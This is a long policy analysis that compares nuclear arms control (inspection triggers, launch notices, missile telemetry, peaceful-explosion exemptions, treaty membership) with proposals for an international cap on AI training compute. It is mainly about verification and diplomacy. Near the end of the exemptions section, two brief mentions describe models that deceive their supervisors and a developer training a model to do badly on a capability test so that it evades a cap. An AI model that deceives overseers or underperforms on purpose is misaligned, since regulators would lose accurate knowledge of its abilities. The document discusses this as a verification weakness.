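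The nuclear treaties contain parts of this idea. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, one party can inspect the other's larger tests without accusing it of a violation, though this depends on the other party honestly declaring the planned yield. Under an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can request access itself, even if the tip came from a state. The CTBT has the worldwide sensors that an automatic trigger would need, but a state still has to request the inspection.

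Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, also favor triggers for AI, because deep access to models and training data would be harder to achieve and justify. They scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, giving extra weight to the depth of access and to inspections that the other side cannot delay or refuse. START I came first with 59 and New START second with 57, while the Biological Weapons Convention got 19. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they measure what an agreement provides for, so New START kept its high score even though Russia stopped admitting inspectors.

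False alarms would be a serious problem for automatic triggers. Suppose the organization monitors 300 large data centers, one of which is violating the limits. Each month, the system has a 90% chance of flagging that site and a 1% chance of flagging each compliant one. It would produce about three false alarms a month, and roughly one alarm in four would be real. With 10,000 smaller sites, one violator and the same error rates, there would be about 100 false alarms a month, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, so inspectors might be able to make the 1,200 extra visits a year that these false alarms would require, but owners would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Automatic triggers would therefore work much better with a high threshold that covers few sites than with a rule like MIRI's.

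The parties would also have to agree on what counts as an anomaly. A successful new product can increase a data center's workload as suddenly as a prohibited run would. If the owners knew the exact threshold, they could spread a run out to stay below it. Much of the data would come from the country under inspection, which could falsify or withhold it.

A government could refuse to let inspectors in even if the trigger for inspections were perfect. The IAEA partly deals with this by treating a failure to verify as a reason for concern in itself. It has also reported a state to the UN Security Council for refusing a special inspection. An AI treaty could count a refused visit as a violation. Other states would then have to decide whether to punish the refusal, and a great power's allies might be as reluctant to punish it as to accuse it.

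## Advance notice and the exchange of technical data

Inspectors learn only what they can see during a visit, so the nuclear treaties also required each government to supply information. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce missile launches and large nuclear tests in advance, report when they moved or converted weapons, and share measurements from missile flights. Notice of a launch reduces surprise, while flight data help the other side check whether a missile is within a limit. No US–Soviet treaty gave either side the right to block the other's launches or tests, but some AI proposals would require a rival's approval before a training run.

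### What the two sides announced

A missile test can look like the start of an attack on radar, and a missile from Russia takes only about half an hour to reach the United States. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper et al., 2026) recounts how Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile from an American submarine in 1995. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

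The first US–Soviet agreements on launch notices had gaps. A 1971 agreement covered only launches that would leave a country's own territory in the direction of the other. A 1972 agreement required warnings to ships and aircraft, but the warnings did not have to mention a missile. The *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) extended notice to every launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine. The launching country has to give only the date, the launch area and the impact area, not the type of missile or the purpose of the flight. It can declare as large an impact area as it likes, and for a submarine launch it only has to name a quarter of an ocean as the launch area.

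Other agreements set different notice periods, depending on what the other side needed the time for.

| Event | When the other side heard | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of a long-range ballistic missile | At least 24 hours before | 1988 launch agreement |
| Major exercise with heavy bombers | At least 14 days before | 1989 exercise agreement |
| Cut in the number of warheads attributed to a missile type | At least 30 days before | START I |
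| Nuclear test with a planned yield above 35 kilotons | More than six months before | 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban |
| Change in a missile's location or status | Usually within five days afterward | New START |

A day's notice is enough to warn a radar crew, but preparing to measure a nuclear test takes much longer because the visitors have to ship equipment and may need a second hole drilled. The 1990 protocol therefore required the testing side to announce the location, depth and type of rock early enough for the other side to decide whether to come.

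Most New START notices were used to check compliance with the treaty rather than to give warning. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) reports a total of 25,449 notices by February 1, 2023, or nearly six a day over twelve years. They covered launches, movements, conversions and new types of equipment. Inspectors could compare the missiles at a base with the latest notices.

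The notices continued when inspections stopped. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* counted 23,609 notices by early April 2022, two years into the pause in inspections and six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Over the next ten months the two sides exchanged another 1,840, about six a day. Russia stopped sending them when it suspended the treaty in February 2023. The United States stopped that June, according to the U.S. Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), but kept announcing launches under the 1988 agreement. Russia said it was doing the same, and in 2024 it notified the United States before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. Alberque and colleagues found no sign that either side stopped announcing launches after New START expired.

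More ambitious plans for notices failed. In 2000 the two countries agreed to extend launch notices to shorter-range missiles and space rockets, and to build a center in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from their early-warning systems. The center never opened because the two countries could not settle disputes over missile defense, funding, liability and taxes. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail. The history of launch notices fits this pattern, but intrusiveness was probably not the only cause of failure, since START I was far more intrusive than the Moscow center and operated for 15 years.

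### What a missile transmits

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements to the ground so that its engineers can see how it performed. This telemetry includes the missile's acceleration and data on each stage, the guidance system and the device that releases the warheads. The other side can pick up the signal with ships, aircraft and ground stations.

Acceleration helps to show how much a missile can carry. Suppose the last stage pushes with a force of 200,000 newtons and the instruments record an acceleration of 50 meters per second squared just before the fuel runs out. The mass at that moment is

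force ÷ acceleration = 200,000 ÷ 50 = 4,000 kilograms.

If the empty stage weighs 1,000 kilograms, the payload weighs about 3,000. An acceleration of 40 would mean a payload of 4,000 kilograms. Telemetry also records each movement the missile makes to release a warhead, so analysts can count how many warheads it has practiced releasing.

If START I had let countries hide their telemetry, they could have hidden extra throw-weight or warheads on a new type of missile. SALT II had banned encryption only where it interfered with verification, and the two sides argued over which Soviet encryption did. START I avoided that argument with a nearly complete ban. According to Baker, the ban covered encrypting the data, jamming the other side's receivers, sending the signal in a narrow beam, and recording the data in a capsule that drops to the ground. Each side could still encrypt its data or use a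 capsule in 11 tests a year.

New START dropped the throw-weight limit and counted the warheads actually on missiles. The Arms Control Association's *New START Near “Finish Line,” Timing Unclear* reports that officials in the talks therefore considered telemetry less relevant. The treaty provided for each side to share telemetry from up to five launches a year, with the exact number agreed annually. For 2011, the two sides agreed on one launch each. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, complained that American negotiators had reduced telemetry from a means of verification to a gesture of transparency.

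That description is fair, but a treaty without a throw-weight limit needed telemetry less. Baker cites the chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, who wrote that "we did not need telemetry measures to confirm compliance." By her account, some senators insisted on keeping the measures because telemetry had been so important to START I. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation described the same pressure during the talks. Negotiators of an AI agreement should therefore choose a limit and a counting rule before they decide which data to exchange. A hardware cap that rates chips by type, as START I rated missiles, would require data on how fast each type runs, but would have much less use for records of what each chip had computed.

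### From notice to approval

MIRI's draft agreement would require developers to give notice, share technical data and get approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Before starting, a developer would have to hand over all its training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and let officials examine the training data under supervision. The officials could also ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

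Under the website version, 30 days of silence from the agency counts as approval. This gives developers little certainty, because *Article IV* lets the agency extend the period as often as it likes, and a developer's only remedy is for its government to appeal against the delay. Approval by silence has a precedent in American drug regulation, which lets a company begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the regulator objects. Scher and colleagues later replaced the 30-day rule with a requirement for written approval, though their commentary still describes the requirement as "reporting but not approval."

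Requiring approval at such a low threshold would be a heavy burden. A run of 10²² FLOP would cost around $7,000 at a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, which many universities and small companies can afford. Each of them would need inspectors from two governments. A run of 10²³ FLOP on 1,000 H100s takes about 28 hours, so even a 30-day review would last about 25 times as long as the training.

The draft has a similar rule for hardware. Parties would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within their own country, and would need approval from the coalition's technical body. China could use its veto to stop an American company from moving chips between two of the company's own data centers. Under New START, the United States only had to report where it had moved a missile.

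### Reporting to one's own government

A government has to know about a private company's training run before it can notify a rival state. Governments knew about nuclear tests because they conducted them, but they need a domestic reporting law to learn about private training runs.

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that a model will cross it. Developers plan large runs well ahead, so the notice can be due before training ends or even before it starts. The developer doesn't need permission to continue.

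The United States had a broader reporting rule for a little over a year. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report ongoing and planned training of models above 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order also required owners to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit peak. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule for regular reports.

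Neither rule provided for notifying a rival government. But officials who already receive such reports could pass on a short summary and would have some basis for checking it.

### The telemetry of a training run

A training run also produces technical records, though it doesn't broadcast them. These records vary widely in how useful they would be for checking a training cap and in what else they would reveal.

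| Record | Use in checking a cap | What else it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of which chips ran, for how long and how busily | An estimate of the total FLOP | How reliable the cluster is and how efficiently the developer uses it |
| Power readings | A rough check on the logs | When the developer runs large experiments |
| Training code and a description of the data | A calculation of FLOP from the model's design | The developer's methods |
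| Checkpoints | A way to repeat part of the run and confirm that it took place as declared | The model itself |

For a cap on FLOP alone, chip logs and power readings would be the best place to start. Daley warns that even these can reveal a lot when a rival combines them with satellite images, hiring and publications. Outages, for example, might show how dependable a country's computing base is. But logs and power readings would reveal far less than the code and checkpoints MIRI wants. MIRI asks for more partly because its draft also restricts training methods, which power readings cannot show.

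Missile telemetry includes nothing closely comparable to a model checkpoint. A recording of a test flight helps a rival understand a missile, but the rival still has to build one. A checkpoint is already a working copy of the model at that stage of training, so it would have to stay inside a jointly secured computing cluster.

START I's ban on encrypting missile test data would also be a poor rule to copy. It worked because missiles sent the data by radio, and the other side could receive it. Unencrypted records from a data center would mainly help thieves and hackers. An AI agreement should instead forbid owners to turn off record-keeping or alter the records. Daley similarly proposes records that show any tampering.

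### Notice without a cap

Daley's model agreement would let the United States and China keep training models of any size. Each would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation, and an undeclared or unmonitored run above that threshold would be a violation. Laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters would keep the records under national law. A jointly run technical office would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access when it found a discrepancy.

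Daley presents advance notice of training runs as a weaker bargain than a cap, but one that could suit both countries if neither expected a small lead to last. Reliable notice gives a government less need to prepare an expensive emergency response to runs that may not exist. But a leading country that thinks its lead could become permanent has little reason to give warning, so Daley's condition may be the hardest one to meet. A declaration could also speed up the competition, because a government that learns of a rival's record-size run may pay for a larger one.

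The 1988 agreement is weaker support for such a deal than its long life suggests. A government has minutes to decide whether a missile launch is an attack, but nobody has to respond that quickly to the start of a training run. Radars and satellites can also detect a long-range missile whether or not its owner announced it, so a missing notice would soon be discovered, while an unannounced training run might never be. Daley's agreement would therefore need much of the same monitoring as a training cap, including a register of chips, though it could use a high threshold and tolerate larger errors in measuring FLOP.

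China has exchanged launch notices with Russia under a 2009 agreement, but has refused a formal arrangement with the United States because of concerns about operational security and intelligence gathering. It did notify the United States, among others, before testing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in 2024. Daley's agreement would require far more from China than launch notices.

A simpler notice could give only the country, the planned start and end dates, and the size of the run to the nearest power of ten. It would reveal no code and little about a laboratory's methods, so either government could offer it without waiting for a verification system. The notice period would have to be much longer than 24 hours to be useful. A frontier run can take as little as 15 days, which gives a rival time to do little more than ask questions. Notice a month or two ahead would leave time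 for talks before the run began. Such notices could not prove that a country had declared everything, but they would take little effort and give officials practice in exchanging information. The launch agreement began in a similar way. The two governments separated it from the unfinished START talks and signed it in May 1988, three years before they signed START I.

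## Exemptions for peaceful uses

The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 required the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other the purpose, time and place of each explosion. Their engineers had been using nuclear explosives to dig craters, release natural gas and map the earth's crust. Any limit on testing had to cover these explosions or exempt them. A cap on AI training would likewise have to cover or exempt large runs for medicine or safety research.

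### What peaceful explosions achieved

The American program, Plowshare, ran from 1958 to 1975 and carried out 27 nuclear tests. Its planners first hoped to dig harbors and canals, including a sea-level replacement for the Panama Canal. But digging with nuclear explosives throws radioactive debris into the air, and the public increasingly objected. The program's most promising use was extracting natural gas. An explosion deep in dense rock opens cracks through which gas can reach a well. Three such tests did increase production, but the gas contained radioactive tritium. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program* puts spending on this work at about $82 million and estimates that 25 years of gas sales would have recovered 15 to 40% of it. Meanwhile, companies were developing ways to fracture rock without nuclear explosives.

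The Soviet program was much larger. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) counts 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988, for 13 uses. More than half of them created underground caverns for storing gas products or sent seismic waves through the crust so that geologists could map it. Others closed runaway gas wells that engineers had failed to close by other means. Nordyke, a former official at the Livermore weapons laboratory, thinks that the seismic mapping and the stimulation of oil wells probably paid off. But almost half of the salt caverns at two sites failed, and Russia has to indefinitely guard more than 100 places where radioactive waste is buried. James Schlesinger, later the US defense secretary, had pointed out in 1971 that peaceful explosions could matter economically only if engineers used them at a great many sites, and that each site would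 be a possible source of radioactivity for the people nearby.

### The same device and the same knowledge

Fifteen of the 27 Plowshare tests were mainly for developing or improving the explosives. Designers wanted a digging device that got nearly all its energy from fusion, because fission produces most of the fallout. Anyone who learns to build a cleaner device also learns something about building weapons. Banning measuring instruments would not have prevented this, because designers could tell that a new idea worked from just the yield or a few specks of debris.

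Negotiators had been trying to solve the problem since 1958. In January 1959 the United States proposed that each side put a stock of existing devices under international watch before a test ban began, and use only those for civil projects. Designers would learn little from exploding an old device, but the stock would not have included the cleaner explosives that digging required. The proposal therefore also allowed new devices if the other side could examine them inside and out. The Soviet Union wanted the blueprints as well. The United States accepted full disclosure in 1961, but the talks ended the next year without a treaty.

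Each government's view of an exemption depended on whether it had a program to protect. In 1958 the chief Soviet delegate at a conference in Geneva said the American program, Plowshare, was a cover for weapons testing. By 1973 Plowshare was fading and the Soviet program was growing, so the Soviets asked for special treatment and the Americans refused.

### India's test of 1974

On May 18, 1974, India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and announced that the explosion was for peaceful purposes. The scholars Abraham and Ramana trace the label partly to the source of the plutonium, a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use only and that used American heavy water supplied on the same condition. The United States had warned India in 1970 that it could not tell a peaceful nuclear explosive from a weapon, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration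 and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no treaty barred it from testing underground, so the "peaceful" label mattered mainly because of India's promises to its suppliers.

The civilian purpose had some basis. Indian scientists had attended international meetings on peaceful explosions and had shown interest in using them to mine copper. But even if India had wanted only copper, it would have learned that its device worked. The Nuclear Weapon Archive concludes that India learned little else and that the test produced nothing of value for civil uses. Raja Ramanna, who had led the design work, said in 1997 that the test "was a bomb". After the test, India lost much of the foreign help its civilian nuclear program depended on.

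### The same limit for both purposes

The Threshold Test Ban of 1974 left peaceful nuclear explosions to a separate treaty. The Soviet Union wanted a limit of 400 to 600 kilotons for them, high enough to dig a canal between two northern river systems. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* reports that the two sides tried hard to find a way to permit explosions above 150 kilotons without helping weapons designers. They found none, so the 1976 treaty limited each peaceful explosion to 150 kilotons, the same limit the Threshold Test Ban set for weapons tests.

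Digging a canal with nuclear explosives takes a row of explosions, so the treaty allowed groups with a combined yield of up to 1,500 kilotons, ten times the limit for a single explosion. Distant seismic stations could not distinguish the explosions in a group, so one could exceed the single-explosion limit or go undeclared without being detected. The treaty therefore required stricter checks for groups with higher combined yields.

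| Planned yield, combined for a group | What the other side could do under the 1976 terms |
|---|---|
| Below 100 kilotons | Receive data on the purpose, place, depth and rock |
| 100 to 150 kilotons | Also send observers to confirm the data, if both sides agreed that this was necessary |
| 150 to 500 kilotons | Measure each explosion with cables close to it |
| 500 to 1,500 kilotons | Also set up seismometers at the site to detect a hidden extra explosion |

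The Soviet Union had never before agreed to observers on its own territory. Neither country later carried out a peaceful explosion large enough to require observers.

The treaty classified explosions by location. Explosions at declared weapon test sites counted as weapon tests, and explosions anywhere else had to serve a peaceful application. An agreed statement added that developing a new explosive was not a peaceful application, so most of the Plowshare tests would have had to take place at a weapon test site. This worked because the limit for peaceful explosions was no higher than the 150-kiloton limit for weapon tests, so a designer could learn nothing from a peaceful explosion that a legal weapon test would not have taught.

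### How the exemption ended

Under a complete ban, any peaceful explosion would give its designers information that the other parties could not legally get. The problem came up in the 1977 test ban talks, where Soviet negotiators informally suggested that the two countries exchange devices, show each other their designs or develop the explosives together. The Americans showed little interest. Within two weeks the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered to stop peaceful explosions for as long as a test ban lasted, but other disputes kept the talks from producing a treaty.

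In the talks that produced the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), China was the main defender of an exemption, although it had never shown any interest in using one. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, said that China did not want developing economies to lose the option completely, the India Environment Portal reported. On June 6, 1996, China agreed to accept a clause for later review instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article VIII* explains that if any party asks, a review conference must consider allowing underground peaceful explosions. If the conference agrees by consensus, it must then work out an amendment that rules out any military benefit. A single party can therefore block the exemption, and the first such conference is not due until ten years after the treaty enters into force.

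### Carve-outs for large training runs

A training cap uses computation as a proxy for what a model can do, but it is a poor proxy for specialized models. A model trained only on weather records cannot write software or plan a cyberattack, no matter how long it trains. Similar arguments apply to models that drive cars or read medical scans. Safety researchers have a different reason to want exemptions, since they may need to study models more capable than the cap allows.

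Both versions of the MIRI draft permit exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of the agency considers safe. An exempt run could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. In the website version, Article IV requires a two-thirds vote of the executive council (ten of its 15 states). Scher and colleagues later gave the decision to the coalition's technical body, subject to a veto by the United States or China. A two-thirds vote could allow a run over the objections of both countries, which neither would readily accept. But with a veto, each could hold back the other's medical or car industry. Neither version of the article gives a test for telling a safe run from a dangerous one.

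Some useful models would not need an exemption. Google DeepMind trained its 2023 weather model GraphCast on 32 Google chips in about four weeks. Even if the chips had run at full speed throughout, training would have used about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fiftieth of the cap.

Evo 2, a model of DNA that the nonprofit Arc Institute released in 2025, would need one. It has 40 billion weights and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so by the usual formula the run took

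6 × 4 × 10¹⁰ × 9.3 × 10¹² = 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or more than twice the cap. Evo 2 can't hold a conversation, and a larger version would not turn into a superintelligence. But it isn't harmless either. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants, because a model that knew them might help someone design a new one. The American reporting order of 2023 had a much lower threshold for biological models for a similar reason. An exemption from MIRI's cap would be reasonable for Evo 2, as long as a separate rule dealt with the biological risk.

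A laboratory might ask to train a general language model with 10²⁵ FLOP to study whether such models deceive the people who supervise them. The research may be valuable and the laboratory sincere, but the training would produce the same model that a company would train to sell, just as India's device would have been the same if India had wanted it only for mining copper. The laboratory would also still have the weights after the study.

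Past proposals for peaceful nuclear explosions suggest two ways to handle this request. The first is to use existing models, as the United States proposed in 1959 to use existing devices. MIRI's draft allows this, because it leaves older models above the cap in place. Researchers could do much of their work on those, though they would learn less about how stronger models behave. The second is a joint project, as Soviet negotiators suggested in 1977. The United States and China would train one model together, keep the only copy in a cluster that both guard, and share the results. That would stop either side from using the model secretly, but staff from both countries would still learn how to train a better one.

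### What could separate permitted runs from forbidden ones

A model's architecture, the way its calculations are arranged, is a weak guide to its use, because developers use the transformer, the standard design for language models, for proteins, images and driving as well. Training methods are a better guide, and the list of approved techniques in MIRI's later draft could apply to exempt runs too. This would resemble the 1976 rule against developing new explosives under a peaceful label. Engineers would still gain experience in running large clusters, which they could apply to any later model.

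Training data are probably the best test for specialized models, since a model that has seen only DNA cannot have learned English. Suppose a developer tried to slip general training into a run the size of Evo 2's. To match the 10²² FLOP that anyone may use without approval, ordinary text would have to make up about 0.45% of the data. If inspectors read 1,000 random passages, their chance of finding some would be

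1 − (1 − 0.0045)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

They would also have to confirm that the developer trained on the data it showed them and that nobody had encoded English text as DNA sequences. The check would be useless for the safety researchers' model, because that model needs the same data as any other language model.

Testing the finished model would come closest to measuring what the cap is meant to control, but by then the model exists. Inspectors could test it during training instead. One possible rule Baker mentions would require training to stop once a model reaches a set level of skill at cyberattacks. That would work well for a DNA model, which should show no such skill. But a developer could train a general model to do badly on the test, and a model for safety research may be worth studying only if it has the abilities the test is supposed to detect.

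### Abuse, uselessness and economic value

The nuclear exemption ended mainly because it was worth little. Cost and public opposition had ended Plowshare before the United States refused an exemption in 1977, and China gave up an exemption it had never used. Abuse had a less direct effect. The two superpowers could legally test weapons underground, so they had little reason to disguise a weapon test as a civil one, and India's "peaceful" label evaded a ban in its supply agreements rather than a test ban. But India had shown that abuse was a real possibility, which gave governments a good reason to refuse the exemption. The Soviet concession in 1977 is the best evidence that usefulness alone might not have saved the exemption, since the Soviet program was still active and had produced some benefits.

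Large AI models have great economic value, so demand for exemptions would probably grow rather than fade. Companies would have a strong reason to describe ordinary products as medical or safety projects. Refusing all exemptions would also give up far more economic value than it did in 1996, and might keep states from agreeing to a cap. Yet most of the value comes from the general models that a cap is meant to stop, so a cap that exempted every valuable use would have little effect.

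Applying one limit to all general models, regardless of who trains them or why, would follow the example of the 1976 treaty and work better than voting on each project's purpose. Specialized models could be exempted based on their training data, which inspectors can check. A higher cap would require fewer exemptions. For example, Evo 2 used about 1/45 of 10²⁶ FLOP, so its developers would not need an exemption if the cap were set at that level.

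## Two-party treaties, open treaties and the states that stay out

A single limit for all general models would bind only the countries that accepted it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty and the CTBT were open to every state, while SALT, the INF Treaty, START I and New START were agreements between Washington and Moscow.

### Why tests and arsenals had different members

States are usually said to want every other state in a test ban, because any state that tests spreads fallout and learns something about weapons. A ceiling, by contrast, makes sense only between arsenals of similar size. In 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 warheads between them, while Britain, France and China had a few hundred each. START I's ceiling of 6,000 warheads would have let any of those three expand its arsenal more than tenfold.

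That explanation is only partly right. The Threshold Test Ban restricts tests but has just two parties, although China and France had also tested devices of more than a megaton. Fallout can't explain why the CTBT was open to all, because underground tests release little of it. A better explanation is that a complete ban makes it harder for states new to nuclear weapons to learn how to build advanced ones.

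Ceilings have also covered more than two states. The Washington Naval Treaty limited five navies of very different sizes, and a 1990 treaty capped the tanks and aircraft of 22 states in Europe. Unequal parties can accept limits under one treaty if they agree on a ratio, though Japan came to resent its ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

Membership seems to have depended mostly on which countries could undermine the agreement by staying out. In the 1970s and 1980s, any country with a bomb program could do that to a test ban, but only the United States and the Soviet Union could undermine a ceiling of thousands of warheads.

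### France and China outside the Partial Test Ban

The Partial Test Ban took effect in October 1963, two months after its signing, because only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had to ratify it. France and China saw it as an attempt to stop them from catching up, and neither has joined. China had some reason for this view, because President Kennedy had told his negotiator to find out whether the Soviet leader would help stop China's bomb program. Kennedy also offered France technical help that would have made atmospheric tests unnecessary, but President de Gaulle turned it down.

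China tested in the atmosphere from 1964 to 1980 and France did so over its Pacific islands from 1966 to 1974, with a combined yield of about 30 megatons. The United States and the Soviet Union had exploded more than five times as much in 1962 alone, so the treaty prevented a great deal of fallout even with two of the five nuclear powers outside it.

France moved its tests underground after Australia and New Zealand sued it at the International Court of Justice. By then it could test under its Pacific atolls, so it gave up little by moving.

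### The 44 states of the CTBT

The CTBT has a much stricter rule for entry into force. It lists the 44 states that took part in the final talks and had nuclear power or research reactors, and all of them must ratify it first. Russia, China and Britain pressed for this rule because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. India objected that other countries had no right to impose a treaty on it and blocked the text in the negotiating conference. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

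Nine of the 44 are missing.

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Signed in 1996; the Senate voted against ratification in 1999 |
| China, Egypt, Iran, Israel | Signed in 1996 but never ratified |
| Russia | Ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify |
| India, Pakistan | Never signed; both tested in 1998 |
| North Korea | Never signed; tested six times from 2006 to 2017 |

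Even small doubts add up under such a rule. If each state had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would is

2 states: 0.95² ≈ 90%

44 states: 0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 10%.

In practice, states also wait for each other. Many diplomats expect China to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty only after the United States does, and Pakistan is unlikely to join before India.

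The Chemical Weapons Convention took the alternative approach of requiring 65 ratifications from any states, and all but four of the world's states have now joined. But under that rule, it could have taken effect without the largest owners of chemical weapons. The Paris climate agreement used a compromise, taking effect once at least 55 parties with 55% of the world's emissions had joined. An AI treaty could similarly take effect once states that together hold, say, 80% of the world's AI chips had joined. Small holders could not veto such a treaty, but the United States still could, because American companies own most of the chips.

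### A growing third party

A two-party ceiling avoids these vetoes but leaves other states free to expand their arsenals. The Soviet Union worried about this as early as SALT I, and declared that it would match any missile submarines America's NATO allies added beyond those they already had or were building. The United States rejected that position.

China's absence became a much larger problem for the INF Treaty. In 2007 the United States and Russia proposed that other countries join the ban, but the proposal failed. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95% of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China were a party. When the United States left in 2019, it cited a banned Russian missile as its legal reason. But the defense secretary said the next day that he wanted to place missiles of the same class in Asia, so China was clearly part of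 the motive.

The first Trump administration wanted China to join any agreement that followed New START. China refused, and one of its senior arms control officials said in 2020 that it would be happy to take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level. Russia responded that if China joined, Britain and France should too. China's position has changed little since. Before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Chatham House reported that China had ruled out discussing the size of its nuclear arsenal, and described this as a barrier to the broad agreement President Trump has talked about.

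Some simple algebra shows why a third power makes ceilings so difficult. Let a, b and c be the American, Russian and Chinese ceilings. If the United States and Russia each insist on matching the other two combined, then

a ≥ b + c and b ≥ a + c.

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2c, so both can be satisfied only if China has no weapons. States can settle for less, for instance by keeping enough warheads to retaliate against both rivals. But an American planner who accepted 1,550 warheads against Russia alone will be less comfortable with that number if China passes 1,000.

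### Who would have to join an AI agreement

Completing a frontier training run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months takes about 250,000 H100-equivalents. In late 2026, only the United States and China have companies that train models at or near the frontier. The American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, and Microsoft and Amazon own enough chips to join them. The best-known Chinese developers are Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are probably short of chips rather than skill. That makes about a dozen companies in two states, whereas nine states have nuclear weapons.

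But other countries are acquiring large stocks of chips. The table uses the earlier assumption that chips run at a third of their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, and each newer chip counts as 2.3 H100s.

| Site or owner | Chips | Time for a frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, United States | 1.5 million H100-equivalents in 2026 | 15 days |
| One of the "gigafactories" that the European Union plans | About 100,000 advanced chips, or 230,000 H100-equivalents | 3 months |
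| G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each | Up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips under American approvals of November 2025, or 80,000 H100-equivalents | 9 months |

These countries would still need skilled staff and good training methods, but hardware alone would not keep them out for long.

An agreement with a stricter training cap therefore needs more states to join it. A cap near 10²⁷ FLOP could work for a while with just the United States and China. MIRI's cap is much lower, and 1,000 H100-equivalents can exceed it in about two and a half weeks. An H100 costs around $34,000, so companies and universities in many countries could afford a cluster of that size. A cap on large stocks of hardware could begin with fewer members, but chips in one country can serve customers in another. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent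 says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centers. A treaty that counted only the chips on each party's territory would miss such rented capacity.

### MIRI's answer to outsiders

Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think the next developer would take perhaps two years to reach the same level if China stopped too but neither country did anything about the others. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, a developer two years behind trains with 1/25 of the leaders' compute. At that rate, a company that can now do training runs of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would match today's frontier runs by late 2028. China's nuclear buildup has taken much longer to become a problem for American and Russian ceilings.

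The proposed coalition starts with the United States and China and tries to include every country. The two form an Executive Council, which can later admit other powerful states or states with particular leverage over AI. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would be obvious candidates for the second group, because they supply advanced chips or the machines and memory needed to make them. Ordinary members get security benefits and access to computing for permitted uses. Countries that stay out face export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, followed if necessary by economic sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, coalition members could take other measures to disrupt a project aimed at superintelligence.

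The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good precedent for the trade controls. It forbids its members to trade certain chemicals with non-members, which gives countries with a chemical industry a reason to join. Controls on chips might work even better, since few countries can make advanced chips, whereas France and China could produce their own plutonium in the 1960s. But such controls would do little about chips that non-members already have.

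Disrupting a foreign project is much riskier. Scher and colleagues compare it to past interventions against violations of arms control and non-proliferation agreements, but those mostly involved states without nuclear weapons, such as Iraq. A state that stays out might be a nuclear power such as Russia or India, and sabotage or an air strike against it could start the kind of war that arms control is supposed to prevent.

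Other governments may also reject a system in which two countries hold the vetoes. India stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it gave five states a privileged position. MIRI's coalition could cause more resentment, because it would give two states control over chips that other countries want for medicine and business. Scher and colleagues want few decision makers so that the council can change the rules quickly. That is reasonable given how fast the technology moves, but it makes joining less attractive to the countries whose cooperation they need.

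The first condition, that the United States and China act together, is the hardest to meet. The United States now uses chip controls against China, but the plan requires the two countries to run such controls jointly against others. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet.

### US–China talks in autumn 2026

China and the United States have at least begun to talk about AI. They held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). President Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results. Under the one on AI, the two sides would set up a regular dialogue on its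 risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and create a communication channel for AI incidents.

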